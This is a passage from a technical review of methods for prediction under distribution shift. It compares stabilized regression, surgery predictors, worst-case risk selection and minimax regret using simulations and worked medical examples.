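For their first simulation, Pfister and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear models, each with 11 variables, one of which was the target. Every variable had at most four direct causes. The means of four variables other than the target shifted between environments. Each model had five training and ten test environments, with 250 records in each environment. The training shifts were drawn between −1 and 1 and the test shifts between −10 and 10.

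Pfister and colleagues compared stabilized regression with least squares on all features, anchor regression and instrumental variables regression. Anchor regression is least squares with an added penalty on the part of the error that differs systematically between environments. A parameter γ sets the penalty's strength, and γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares. In the running example, the weight on X2 is 1/(3 + 2γ), which least squares would choose if the training offsets were ±√γ instead of ±1. A larger γ therefore protects against larger shifts of the kind seen in training. Instrumental variables regression protects against shifts of any size. They approximated it by setting γ to 1,000, which reduces the weight on X2 to 0.0005. For anchor regression itself, they chose γ by cross-validation across the training environments.

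In 542 of the 1,000 models, the stable blanket was the same as the Markov blanket, which happens when none of the shifting variables is a child of Y. Using all the features is then safe, and all methods had similar errors on the test environments, though instrumental variables regression was slightly worse. Pfister and colleagues attribute this to its higher variance.

In the other 458 models, at least one child of Y shifted. Least squares and anchor regression did not generalize to the test environments. The test shifts were much larger than any in training, so cross-validation could not tune anchor regression for them. Stabilized regression had lower errors than instrumental variables regression, although both aim for the same ideal predictor.

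Stabilized regression still had much higher errors in these 458 models than in the 542. Pfister and colleagues explain that the method now has to detect which subsets are stable as well as which predict well, and that stability is much harder to detect. In the worst cases, it failed to tell stable subsets from unstable ones. Changing the stability threshold gave similar results.

They also checked the feature rankings on the 386 models in which the stable and non-stable blankets were both non-empty. The normal run recovered the stable blanket better than any other method. The run without the stability cutoff recovered the Markov blanket about as well as least squares, and the difference between the two runs was the best at recovering the non-stable blanket.

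This is good evidence that the method can find stable features when the test shifts are large, but the design favours it in two ways. First, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, so the largest test shifts were 20 standard deviations. In the running example, an offset of that size raises the risk of the pooled regression to 16.4, while the risk of {X1, X3} stays at 0.50. With moderate shifts, pooled regression could well have done better. Second, the same four variables shifted in training and testing, so no feature that was stable in training became unstable in testing.

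The simulation also does not isolate the effect of averaging. Pfister and colleagues conclude from the comparison with instrumental variables regression that averaging can outperform a direct search for the ideal predictor. However, stabilized regression also differs from that method in testing subsets one by one. To measure what averaging adds, the simulation would need a competitor that runs the same tests but uses only the most predictive subset that passes, and it did not include one.

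### A simulation with 1,001 variables

The second simulation had 1,001 variables, including the target, and its graph averaged about one arrow per variable. Only children of Y shifted, each with probability 0.9 and over the same ranges as before. Five training environments with 100 records each gave 500 records for 1,000 candidate features. Least squares is not usable with so few records, so the competitors were the Lasso and Lasso-based versions of anchor and instrumental variables regression. Stabilized regression first used the Lasso to cut the features to ten.

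The stable and Markov blankets coincided in 643 of the 1,000 models and differed in the other 357. Stabilized regression predicted well in both groups, and its lead over instrumental variables regression was larger than with 11 variables. The feature rankings, checked on 248 models, showed the same pattern as before. So Lasso screening did not prevent good predictions here, even though it does not account for stability.

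### Classification

Kühne and colleagues extend stabilized regression to classification for settings where the causal graph is unknown but data are available from at least two training environments. The target is 0 or 1, and each subset predictor is the probability that Y = 1 given the features in S. An average of probabilities is still a probability, so the estimator's formula stays the same. Invariance also becomes simpler because a binary variable's mean determines its distribution. Requiring the same conditional mean in every environment is therefore the same as requiring the same conditional distribution.

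The scores have to change when the target is binary. The Brier score or the log loss can replace the squared error. The two stability tests described above assume normal noise with constant variance, but the variance of a binary target depends on its probability and so on the features. Even for an invariant subset, the residuals can then have different distributions in two environments with different feature values. A suitable test checks whether the environment still helps predict Y once the features in S are known. For example, one can fit a logistic regression on S with and without the environment label and compare the two fits.

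Averaging has an extra benefit under the log loss, which is very large when a predictor gives a probability near 0 to an event that then happens. If one of two predictors does this and the other gives the event a probability of 0.5, their average is at least 0.25, so the loss is at most 1.4.

Kühne and colleagues warn that people who react to the predictor, like the insurer's customers, can produce feature values outside the range of the training data. A subset predictor then has to extrapolate, and invariance does not guarantee that the fitted model does so correctly. The same is true for regression.

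### Other ways to weight the subsets

Equal weights ignore some information, because a subset that passed the stability test with a p-value of 0.02 counts as much as one with a p-value of 0.9. Two recent methods replace the cutoffs with graded scores.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, compute the probability that each subset S is the invariant one. They multiply the subset's prior probability by one ratio for every training record. The ratio is the likelihood of Y given the features in S under a model fitted to all environments, divided by its likelihood under a model fitted only to that record's environment. If the subset is invariant, the two models are nearly the same and each ratio is close to 1; otherwise the product of the ratios is very small. Wu, Yin and colleagues prove that, with enough records and environments, the probability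 concentrates on the true invariant subset, and that it does so faster when the environments differ more.

This guarantee assumes that there is only one invariant subset. If there are several, the probability spreads over all of them, as Wu and colleagues point out, and the formula does not favor those that predict well. In the running example, with known distributions and a uniform prior, each of the four invariant subsets, including the empty set, gets a probability of 1/4. Averaging their predictors with these weights gives a risk of 0.70, which is worse than using X3 alone. Prediction would therefore require an added predictiveness criterion like that of stabilized regression. The probabilities are still more informative than a list of subsets that passed a test when the goal is to identify invariant features.

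In simulations with 450 features, they also compared an approximate version of their method, which uses all the features, with several methods that first used the Lasso to select ten. As the number of environments grew to 40, the approximate method recovered the exact invariant subset almost every time. The screened methods almost never did, mainly because the Lasso had already dropped some of the features in that subset. Exact recovery is a stricter standard than good prediction, which is possible without a few of the features, but the result suggests that Lasso screening can do more damage than the simulation with 1,001 variables indicates.

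Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, score a subset by its average loss over the training environments plus λ times the variance of the loss between environments, where λ sets the importance of stability. A lower score is better. Because they cannot score every subset, they give each feature a weight between 0 and 1 and sample sets of weights at random, moving towards lower scores. A diffusion model, trained on candidate subsets from standard feature-selection methods, steers the sampling towards plausible combinations of features.

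The table compares the three approaches in the running example with unlimited data.

| Features | Invariant | Weight in stabilized regression | Probability of being the invariant subset | Loss-and-variance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | yes | 0 | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| X1 | yes | 0 | 1/4 | 1.00 |
| X3 | yes | 0 | 1/4 | 0.67 |
| X1, X3 | yes | 1 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| X2 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| X1, X2 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
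| X2, X3 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| X1, X2, X3 | no | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

The loss-and-variance score is best for the full set, which is not invariant, and no choice of λ changes this. Malarkkan and colleagues fit a separate predictor in each environment, so each predictor can correct for its own site's offset. The loss is then 1/3 at both sites and its variance is zero. Fitting a single predictor to the pooled data would not help here, because its risk is 0.40 at both c = +1 and c = −1. Equal loss in two environments does not imply that Y relates to the features in the same way in both. Malarkkan and colleagues also use invariant causal prediction to steer the sampling towards features that look invariant, and in a case like this one, that step would have to provide the protection against X2. They report that their method performs better under distribution shift than feature-selection methods based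 on sparsity, decision trees or repeated subsampling.

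## Choosing the subset with the lowest estimated worst-case risk

The most-predictive rule and stabilized regression both reject a subset if the relation between its features and Y changes across environments. In the running example this excludes X2, and it would also exclude any feature that X2 influences, though such features can still hold usable information. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) recovers some of that information by predicting as if someone had set the mutable variables by intervention. This method yields a separate stable predictor for each set of features it conditions on, and the paper chooses among them by held-out error in the training data. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) argues that this criterion can pick the wrong predictor, and proposes estimating each predictor's worst-case risk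 and choosing the predictor with the lowest.

### The surgery predictor

The method starts from a causal graph and a list of mutable variables, usually supplied by someone who knows the problem. The other features are called stable. Their equations are the same in every environment, but their distributions may differ because a stable feature can have a mutable cause.

Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it, in the same way at every hospital. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. Aspirin use is mutable because each hospital has its own prescribing policy.

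The only invariant subset here is the empty one, so an ordinary invariant predictor would give every patient the same probability of cancer. Aspirin use is evidence of smoking and hence of cancer, but the strength of that evidence depends on the hospital's policy. Chest pain alone isn't invariant either, because how much pain patients report depends on how many of them take aspirin.

The surgery predictor instead asks how likely cancer would be if someone had assigned aspirin to the patient regardless of smoking. In the notation of causal inference, this is P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)), and in this graph it is proportional to

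P(cancer) · P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

Neither factor involves the prescribing policy. Suppose that 10% of patients have cancer, and that pain occurs in 80% of cancer patients without aspirin and 60% with it, and in 20% of other patients without aspirin and 10% with it. For a patient in pain, the predicted probability of cancer is then 31% without aspirin and 40% with it, because pain despite a painkiller is a stronger sign of cancer. For a patient without pain, it is 2.7% without aspirin and 4.7% with it, because aspirin may be hiding the pain. The predictor uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but not as evidence of smoking.

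The general recipe is easiest to see when there are no hidden variables. The joint distribution is then a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. The surgery predictor deletes the factors of the mutable variables and keeps the rest:

p(y | stable features, do(mutable variables)) ∝ p(y | parents of Y) · Π p(x_i | parents of X_i), with the product over the stable features.

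A mutable variable loses its own factor, but its value still appears in the factors of the variables it influences. An ordinary invariant subset often cannot include this information.

In the running example, the surgery predictor is the same as the predictor built on {X1, X3}, because X2 influences nothing. Suppose we add a feature X4 = Y + X2 + N4, where N4 is independent standard normal noise. X4 could be a score from a second device that adds its own measurement of the disease to the X2 reading. No invariant subset contains X4, because X4 includes the offset c, so the best invariant subset is still {X1, X3}, with a risk of 1/2. But X4 − X2 equals Y + N4, which measures Y without the offset. The surgery predictor is now (X1 + X3 + X4 − X2)/3 and has a risk of 1/3 at every offset.

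### Selection by held-out loss

With hidden variables, the training data do not always determine the interventional distribution. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore search over sets of stable features to condition on:

1. For each set Z of stable features, run the ID algorithm. This procedure takes the graph and decides whether the training data determine P(Y | Z, do(mutable variables)). If they do, it returns a formula for it.
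2. Fit the terms of the formula, using any suitable model.
3. Measure the loss on held-out data from the training environments.
4. Return the predictor with the lowest loss, or report failure if no set worked.

They prove that this search returns only stable predictors and fails only when no stable surgery predictor exists. They also prove that every ordinary invariant subset predictor is a surgery predictor, so the search covers every predictor that the most-predictive rule could select given the graph. The method also works when the equation for Y changes between environments, provided Y has stable effects. In the aspirin example, it would then drop P(cancer) and use only P(pain | cancer, aspirin).

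They tested the method on simulated data from the aspirin graph, with linear equations and ten training environments that differed in how strongly smoking affected aspirin use. The most-predictive rule should find only the empty set here, and so predict the mean of Y. Its error and the surgery predictor's error both stayed steady as the prescribing policy moved away from the training range, and the surgery predictor's was lower. Pooled regression had the lowest error of the three close to the training policies, but its error grew quickly farther away. In a second simulation, the effect of smoking on cancer varied instead. The mean of Y was then no longer a stable prediction, and only the surgery predictor's error stayed roughly constant.

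Their worst-case guarantee is narrower than the stability guarantee. They prove that the surgery predictor conditioning on all stable features has the lowest worst-case squared error if it either reduces to the predictor of an ordinary invariant subset or does not depend on the values of the mutable variables. The aspirin example meets neither condition, since the prediction changes with aspirin use. They also show that their predictor is optimal among the relations that carry over directly to new environments, and conclude that without further assumptions it is the best method one can train in any environment and use in any other. Liu and colleagues show that this conclusion is false for worst-case risk.

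### When all the stable features are best

Liu and colleagues consider predictors of the form E[Y | X_S′, do(X_M)], where X_M are the mutable variables and S′ is any subset of the stable features. They look for the S′ with the lowest worst-case risk over all environments where the mutable variables' equations can change arbitrarily and the other equations stay fixed. Unlike Subbaswamy and colleagues, they assume no hidden common causes.

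Their first result is a graph condition under which the whole stable set is best. Let W be all descendants of Y's mutable children that are not themselves mutable children of Y. If Y has no arrow into W, no smaller set of stable features has a lower worst-case risk.

The proof uses the product formula above. If Y has no arrow into W, the factors for the variables in W don't contain y, so they cancel when the product is scaled to sum to one. This leaves the ordinary distribution of Y given the features that are neither in W nor mutable children, and those features form an invariant subset. The worst-case theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues then applies, because the adversary can make all the other features useless, as the theorem requires. If the adversary replaces the mutable children with pure noise, their descendants carry no further information about Y either. Liu and colleagues also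 prove the converse, that if Y has an arrow into W, the surgery predictor does not reduce to an ordinary conditional distribution. Kühne and colleagues use the same graphical condition, written differently, in their 2026 results on the stable blanket.

The original running example satisfies the condition because X2 has no descendants. Adding X4 violates it, since Y points to X4 and X4 is a descendant of X2. In the lung disease example, the condition fails if the disease keeps people off work directly as well as through their cough.

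The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With X4 in the running example, the surgery predictor on all the stable features has a risk of 1/3 in every environment, lower than that of any smaller set. Changes in X2 don't affect this risk, because X2 shifts X4 by an amount that the predictor subtracts exactly. Using all the stable features can be a problem when a mutable variable changes how informative one of them is.

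### A counterexample with three variables

Liu and colleagues prove that the whole stable set can be the wrong choice, using an example with three binary variables. Y points to a mutable variable and a stable one, and the mutable variable also points to the stable one. Suppose Y is an illness, the mutable variable is a contrast agent that a clinic may give before a scan, and the stable variable is the scan result. Doctors decide whether to give the agent partly from signs of the illness, and clinics differ in how they decide.

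Suppose, with rounder numbers than the paper's, that 10% of patients are ill. With the agent, the scan is positive in 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones. Without it, the scan is positive in half of each group, so it gives no information about who is ill. The scan behaves this way at every clinic.

There are two stable predictors. The first ignores the scan. Giving someone the agent does not make them ill, so this predictor gives everyone a probability of 0.1. The second uses the scan and treats the agent as set by intervention:

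- Without the agent, it predicts 0.1.
- With the agent and a positive scan, it predicts 0.09/(0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5.
- With the agent and a negative scan, it predicts 0.01/(0.01 + 0.81) = 0.012.

The table gives the risk of both predictors under four clinic policies.

| Who gets the agent | Risk without the scan | Risk with the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.090 | 0.055 |
| Only ill patients | 0.090 | 0.041 |
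| Nobody | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Only healthy patients | 0.090 | 0.104 |

Under the last policy, the scan cannot detect any ill patients because none of them gets the agent. They receive a prediction of 0.1, the same as from the predictor without the scan. Healthy patients do get the agent, and one in ten of them has a false positive and receives a prediction of 0.5. The predictor with the scan therefore has a worst-case risk of 0.104, compared with 0.090 for the predictor without it, which uses less of the stable information.

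In Liu and colleagues' version, one person in a thousand has Y = 1 and the stable variable is 99.9% accurate when it is informative. The same calculation gives worst-case risks of about 0.00125 and 0.00100.

The theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doesn't rule this out because it assumes an adversary who can shuffle the features that a predictor leaves out. Here the adversary controls only the agent. The scan follows a fixed equation, so the adversary cannot make it useless at clinics that give the agent.

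Held-out loss does not reveal that the predictor with the scan has the higher worst-case risk. Suppose that two training clinics give the agent to 90% of their ill patients, and to 30% and 60% of their healthy patients respectively. The predictor with the scan then has a risk of about 0.05 at both clinics, far below 0.09, so the rule of Subbaswamy and colleagues selects it. Kühne and colleagues construct another example, with a three-valued target, in which the rule also selects the predictor with the higher worst-case risk.

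This shows that the two criteria can disagree, but not which one to use. Using the scan raises the risk by 0.014 under a policy that no sensible clinic would adopt, and lowers it by 0.035 or more under two policies that are easy to imagine. Someone who rules out the first policy should use the scan. The worst-case criterion is right if the mutable variable could depend on Y in any way, for instance because an opponent controls it.

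### Estimating the worst case

To apply the criterion, we need a predictor's largest risk over all mechanisms for the mutable variables, including random ones. Liu and colleagues prove that it is enough to consider mechanisms that set each mutable variable to a fixed function of its parents.

The four policies in the table show why. They are the only policies that use the patient's illness to decide, without randomness, whether to give the agent. A clinic that gives the agent to 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones mixes the four, so its risk is a weighted average of their risks and cannot exceed the largest. The general proof applies the same reasoning separately to each combination of the parents' values. With several mutable variables, it goes through them in causal order.

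With continuous variables there are infinitely many functions, so they search for the worst one with a neural network. The procedure for a given set S′ of stable features is as follows:

1. Shuffle the values of the mutable variables among the records, which breaks their dependence on their causes.
2. Recompute the features that the mutable variables influence, using equations estimated from the training data.
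3. Regress Y on the features in S′ and the mutable variables in this artificial data. The result is the surgery predictor for S′.
4. Take a second neural network, h, whose inputs are the parents of the mutable variables and whose outputs are new values for them. Generate data in which h sets the mutable variables, and recompute the features they influence.
5. Train h to make the squared error of the predictor from step 3 as large as possible. That error is the estimated worst-case risk of S′.

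The method then uses the set with the lowest estimate. In the running example with X4, steps 1 to 3 would shuffle the X2 readings, compute new X4 values from them, and give best weights of 1/3 on X1, X3 and X4 and −1/3 on X2. Liu and colleagues show that this part requires recomputing only the stable children of Y that descend from a mutable child, which here is just X4.

The theorem is exact, but the estimate can be wrong in two ways. Training h may stop before it reaches the worst function, so that the worst-case risk is underestimated. The network may also output values of the mutable variables that never occurred in training, where the fitted equations and the fitted predictor are extrapolating. Liu and colleagues assume that all the equations are continuous and bounded, but a bound on the true equations does not make the fitted ones accurate at those values.

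### What the data must reveal first

The procedure requires knowing which variables are mutable, which of them are children of Y, which features descend from them, and the parents of every feature that has to be recomputed. Subbaswamy and colleagues get this from a graph drawn by experts. Liu and colleagues learn it from the training environments with methods based on CD-NOD, an algorithm for causal discovery from data whose distribution changes.

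CD-NOD treats the environment label as an additional variable. Two variables are neighbours in the graph if they remain dependent whatever set of other variables we condition on, and a feature is mutable if it is a neighbour of the label. The algorithm finds mutable children of Y by testing how conditioning changes the dependence between Y and the label. In the running example, Y is independent of the site overall but depends on it among patients with the same X2 reading, because the same reading indicates milder disease at a site with a higher offset. This happens only if the site and Y both influence X2, so the arrow runs from Y to X2. Similar tests then trace the descendants of X2. If two neighbouring variables are both mutable, the algorithm compares estimates of dependence for the two possible directions.

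Once these parts of the graph are known, checking the graphical condition is simple. All the variables in W are descendants of Y, so Y has an arrow into W exactly when Y is a neighbour of some variable in W. If Y has no neighbour in W, the method uses all the stable features and skips estimating worst-case risks.

This step assumes that there are no hidden common causes, which excludes the aspirin example. It also assumes that the independences in the data match those implied by the graph, and that the equation for every mutable variable changed between at least two training environments.

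The last assumption is the most demanding. Like the most-predictive rule, the method treats a feature as stable if it first shifts at a new site. The worst-case search therefore covers arbitrarily large changes, but only in variables that have already been seen to change.

### Searching over equivalence classes

Estimating the worst-case risk requires training neural networks for each set of stable features, which takes much more computation than fitting a regression. Liu and colleagues reduce the number of sets by grouping those that must give identical predictions.

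Two sets are equivalent if they share a subset of features that makes all their other features uninformative about Y, with the mutable variables held fixed by intervention. For example, let one feature be a scan result and another a radiologist's grade based only on the scan. The sets {scan} and {scan, grade} are equivalent, because someone who has seen the scan learns nothing more about the disease from the grade. Their predictors are the same and have the same risk in every environment, so one estimate is enough for both. The set {grade} is not equivalent to {scan}, since the scan may still be informative when the grade is known.

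The saving from grouping equivalent subsets depends on the graph. If 25 stable features form a single chain leading away from Y, only the feature nearest Y in each subset matters, and the 33.6 million subsets fall into 26 classes. Five separate chains of five features give 6⁵ = 7,776 classes. If all 25 features are direct effects of Y with no other links, no two subsets are equivalent, so grouping saves nothing.

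The algorithm that finds the classes starts with the neighbours of Y, because knowing one neighbour can't make another uninformative about Y. For each subset of neighbours, it works out how the remaining features relate to Y when the neighbours in the subset are known and the others are hidden. It repeats this on the remaining features until none of them is connected to Y. It doesn't need the true graph, because any graph that implies the same independences gives the same classes.

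Liu and colleagues describe their search as polynomial, which is true when most features have at most two neighbours and lie on a few long chains, and the number of features with more than two neighbours grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of features. In a dense graph, the number of classes is still exponential. In their Alzheimer's application, 25 stable variables gave 25,307 classes.

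### A greedy alternative

In *Finding Invariant Predictors Efficiently via Causal Structure*, Lee, Rahman and Kocaoglu (2023) also address the computation time of the search, but for the surgery predictor. They derive a graphical criterion for when the data determine a conditional interventional distribution, and combine it with a greedy search instead of trying every conditioning set. In simulated and semi-synthetic experiments, their algorithm, ID4IP, was much faster than the exhaustive search and predicted about as well.

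Kühne and colleagues point out that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, but that Lee and colleagues do not prove that the predictor it returns is worst-case optimal. Predicting as well as the exhaustive search would not guarantee this, as the contrast-agent example shows. Lee and colleagues save time by settling for a stable predictor that does well, while Liu and colleagues skip only redundant sets, which does not affect the comparison of worst cases.

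Greedy searches can also miss good subsets. *sHAIL-Causal* (2026) found this for invariant causal prediction when it compared a greedy search that adds one variable at a time with an exhaustive search. More data improved the exhaustive search but not the greedy one, so a lack of data was not the cause. Steps that seemed to improve invariance led the greedy search towards noise variables, and neither backtracking nor restarting from several random orders fixed this. The result may not carry over to ID4IP, which gets from the graph what the greedy search in *sHAIL-Causal* has to infer from invariance in the data. It is more relevant to the greedy search of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, which also moves one feature at a time based on invariance tests.

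### Synthetic experiments

Liu and colleagues tested their method on data from a known graph in which each variable was a function of a weighted sum of its parents, plus noise. They drew the functions at random from four types, including the identity and the sigmoid. They multiplied the equations of the mutable variables by a factor that differed between environments. The data covered 20 environments with 100 records each. In each of five repetitions, they trained on ten environments chosen at random and tested on the other ten.

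In the first setting, the graph met their condition, so the whole stable set should be best. In the second, they added one arrow from a mutable child of Y to a stable child of Y, which broke the condition. The table gives the largest mean squared error over the ten test environments, averaged over the repetitions, for six of the ten methods they compared.

| Method | Condition holds | Condition fails |
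|---|---|---|
| All features, ignoring environments | 1.336 | 1.861 |
| Causal parents only | 1.855 | 2.331 |
| Most predictive invariant subset | 1.211 | 1.254 |
| Anchor regression | 0.938 | 1.377 |
| Surgery predictor, chosen by held-out loss | 0.926 | 1.101 |
| Surgery predictor, chosen by estimated worst-case risk | 0.926 | 1.079 |

The largest gains come from the surgery predictor itself. Under either selection rule, its error was lower than that of the most predictive invariant subset, by 24% in the first setting and at least 12% in the second. This supports the idea that mutable variables hold usable information. Predicting from the causal parents alone did worst in both settings.

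Evidence for the new selection rule is weaker. The two rules tied in the first setting, as the theorem predicts. In the second, the worst-case rule's error was 2% lower, but the held-out rule's error varied by about 0.1 across repetitions, several times that difference. IB-IRM, which compresses the features into a representation on which one predictor should work in every training environment, also reached an error of 1.079. The worst-case rule's error did vary less between test environments, with a standard deviation of 0.034 against 0.057 for the held-out rule.

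Liu and colleagues also ranked all the stable subsets by each criterion and compared the rankings with each subset's largest error over the test environments. In the second setting, this error tended to rise with estimated worst-case risk but fall with held-out loss, so the subsets that looked best on held-out data tended to do worst. These trends support the estimator more directly than the averages in the table. But a rule that ranks subsets in the wrong order should lose by more than 2%, unless the subsets near the top of both rankings have similar errors in this design.

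The test environments were also milder than those the method is designed for. They came from the same random process as the training environments and differed only in the size of a multiplier, whereas the estimator is meant to protect against mechanisms that can be any function of the parents. If the method works as intended, a test with a deliberately chosen mechanism, like the clinic that gives the agent only to healthy patients, would show a larger difference.

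On these data, the subsets' largest errors had a standard deviation of 0.008 within a class, compared with 1.000 between the classes' averages. Evaluating one subset per class therefore lost almost no information about worst-case risk.

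## Judging subsets by regret instead of risk

Regret accounts for how much of a predictor's error a better predictor could have avoided, while worst-case risk, the criterion of Liu and colleagues, does not. The two criteria often select the same predictor, but a small example by Kühne, Schur and Peters shows that they can select opposite ones.

### The two criteria

Suppose we have a list of candidate predictors, such as those built on different invariant subsets, and a family of environments in which we may have to use them. As before, R_e(f) is the risk of predictor f in environment e. Let R*_e be the lowest risk any predictor could reach in e.

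- Minimax risk selects the candidate with the smallest value of max_e R_e(f).
- Minimax regret selects the candidate with the smallest value of max_e [R_e(f) − R*_e].

For squared error, R*_e is the average variance of Y given all the features in environment e. A predictor must use every feature, including the mutable ones, optimally for that environment to reach it. Statisticians usually credit the regret criterion to Leonard Savage, who proposed it in 1951 as a correction to Abraham Wald's minimax-risk rule.

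The main argument for regret is that an environment with a lot of unavoidable noise can dominate the worst-case risk, even if the choice of predictor hardly matters there. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example with no features and two candidates, one that always predicts 0.3 and one that always predicts 0.6. In the first environment, the target is always 0.1. In the second, it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so every predictor has a risk of at least 0.25.

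| Prediction | Risk, first environment | Risk, second environment | Worst-case risk | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Minimax risk selects 0.6 because it is better by 0.03 in the noisy environment, although it is worse by 0.21 in the other one. Minimax regret, with regret measured relative to the better of the two candidates, selects 0.3.

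Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) give the general reason in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*. A predictor's squared-error risk in an environment is the noise variance there plus the average squared distance between the predictor and that environment's best predictor. Regret subtracts the best achievable risk, which removes the noise variance, so the minimax-regret solution doesn't depend on how noisy each environment is.

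There are also good arguments for risk. Worst-case risk bounds the error that users will suffer, whereas a small regret does not. If a clinic can only tolerate errors up to some limit, it doesn't help to know that no other predictor would have done much better. Regret also compares each candidate with a predictor tuned to an environment that nobody can identify in advance. Worst-case risk, unlike regret, requires no estimate of R*_e.

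Risk and regret rank subsets in the same order if the best achievable risk is the same in every environment, since regret is then risk minus a constant. This holds in the running example, where the best predictor for a site corrects X2 for the offset there and has a risk of 1/3 for every c. The regrets of the four invariant subsets are therefore 5/3 for the empty set, 2/3 for {X1}, 1/3 for {X3} and 1/6 for {X1, X3}.

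They also agree if each candidate has the same risk in every environment. A candidate's worst-case regret is then its risk minus the smallest R*_e, which is the same for all candidates. Kühne and colleagues note that predictors built on invariant subsets have constant risk in linear models with normal noise, so worst-case regret and worst-case risk rank the invariant subsets in the same order there. The choices can differ only if both the best achievable risk and the risk of at least one candidate vary between environments.

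### An example in which the criteria disagree

In the example with a three-valued target, held-out loss selects the predictor with the higher worst-case risk. The example has the same graph as the contrast-agent example, with X2 as the mutable variable and X1 as the stable one. Suppose Y is the change in a patient's condition, which is −1 (worse), 0 (unchanged) or 1 (better) with equal probability. X2 records whether a monitoring device is on, and X1 is its reading. If the device is on, the reading is 0 for patients who got worse and 1 for all others. If it is off, the reading is 0 or 1 with equal probability, regardless of the patient's condition.

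The three environments differ only in who has the device on:

- In the training environment, it is on for 3/4 of the patients whose condition changed and 1/4 of those whose condition did not.
- In the first deployment environment, it is on only for patients whose condition did not change.
- In the second deployment environment, it is always off.

The stable blanket is empty, so its predictor is the mean of Y, which is 0, and has risk 2/3 everywhere. The other candidate is the surgery predictor, which treats the device as switched on or off by intervention. It predicts 0 if the device is off, −1 if it is on with reading 0, and 1/2 if it is on with reading 1.

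If the device is on, the surgery predictor's squared error is 0 for patients who got worse and 1/4 for the others. If the device is off, the error is 0 for unchanged patients and 1 for the others. The table gives the resulting average errors.

| Environment | Worse | Unchanged | Better | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1/4 | 1/16 | 7/16 | 1/4 |
| First deployment | 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Second deployment | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |

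The surgery predictor's worst-case risk is 3/4, compared with 2/3 for the stable-blanket predictor, so minimax risk selects the latter.

To get the regrets, we need the best achievable risk in each environment. Kühne and colleagues give the risks above, but we calculated the best achievable risks and all the regrets for this reference.

In the training environment, there are three cases:

1. The device is off. Patients are equally likely to have got worse or better, so the best prediction is 0. Those whose condition changed have an error of 1 and make up 1/6 of all patients, which adds 1/6 to the risk.
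2. The device is on and reads 0. The patient must have got worse, so the error is 0.
3. The device is on and reads 1. This group makes up 1/3 of all patients, and 3/4 of them got better while the rest did not change. The best prediction is 3/4, the variance is 3/16, and the group adds 1/16 to the risk.

The total is 1/6 + 1/16 = 11/48, or about 0.23. In the first deployment environment, a predictor that could identify the patients who had the device on would predict 0 for them without error. The other 2/3 of patients were equally likely to get worse or better, and their readings are coin flips, so the best achievable risk is 2/3. In the second environment, the features carry no information, and the best achievable risk is again 2/3.

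| Environment | Best achievable risk | Regret, surgery predictor | Regret, stable blanket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 11/48 | 1/48 | 7/16 |
| First deployment | 2/3 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Second deployment | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst case | | 1/12 | 7/16 |

Minimax regret therefore selects the surgery predictor. Its regret relative to the best predictor is 0.08 in its worst environment, while the stable-blanket predictor's regret is 0.44 in the training environment, where the device is very informative.

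If we leave the training environment out of the family, regret favors the stable-blanket predictor again, since its worst-case regret is 0 and the surgery predictor's is 1/12. The case for the surgery predictor therefore depends entirely on whether conditions like those in training can recur. If they can, regret includes the accuracy that the stable-blanket predictor would lose there, whereas the worst-case risk of 2/3 is the same with or without the training environment.

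Minimax risk still selects the stable blanket, and minimax regret still selects the surgery predictor, if we go beyond the three environments and let the device be on or off depending on the patient's condition in any way. The surgery predictor then has a worst-case risk of 3/4 and a worst-case regret of 5/12, which occurs if the device is on for everyone except the patients who got better. The stable-blanket predictor's worst-case risk and regret are both 2/3.

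With the original three environments, the regret criterion favors a weighted average of the candidates over either one alone, if combining them is allowed. An average with 80% on the surgery predictor and 20% on the stable-blanket predictor has a worst-case regret of about 0.05, lower than that of either candidate, and a worst-case risk of 0.72.

### Fitting a predictor to minimize regret

The published work on regret across environments discussed here fits one predictor on all the features to minimize its largest regret, rather than selecting among invariant subsets. Most of it does not use invariance.

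Freni and colleagues do not assume that an invariant subset exists. They minimize the largest risk over the training environments, measured by squared error, regret, or a third measure that compares the squared error with that of always predicting zero. They prove that, for each measure, no mixture of the training environments gives a larger value than the worst single environment.

A predictor's risk on a mixture of environments is the weighted average of its risks in the individual environments. The best achievable risk on the mixture is at least the weighted average of the best achievable risks in the individual environments, because a single predictor must be used in all the environments. The regret on the mixture is therefore at most the weighted average of the regrets, which cannot exceed the largest of them.

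This guarantee doesn't cover new environments outside the range of the training data. In the running example, the pooled regression on all three features has a regret of 0.067 at both training sites, compared with 0.167 for {X1, X3}. Minimizing the worst regret in training would therefore favour the pooled regression, which is less accurate at c = 3. An invariant predictor leaves out X2 by design, which adds to its regret at every site where X2 would have helped.

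The same problem affects a reading of invariant risk minimization (IRM) that Agarwal and Zhang describe. IRM looks for a predictor that is close to optimal in every training environment, and in their formulation it minimizes the pooled risk subject to a limit ε on the regret in each one. In the running example, any ε between 0.067 and 0.167 would admit the pooled regression and exclude {X1, X3}.

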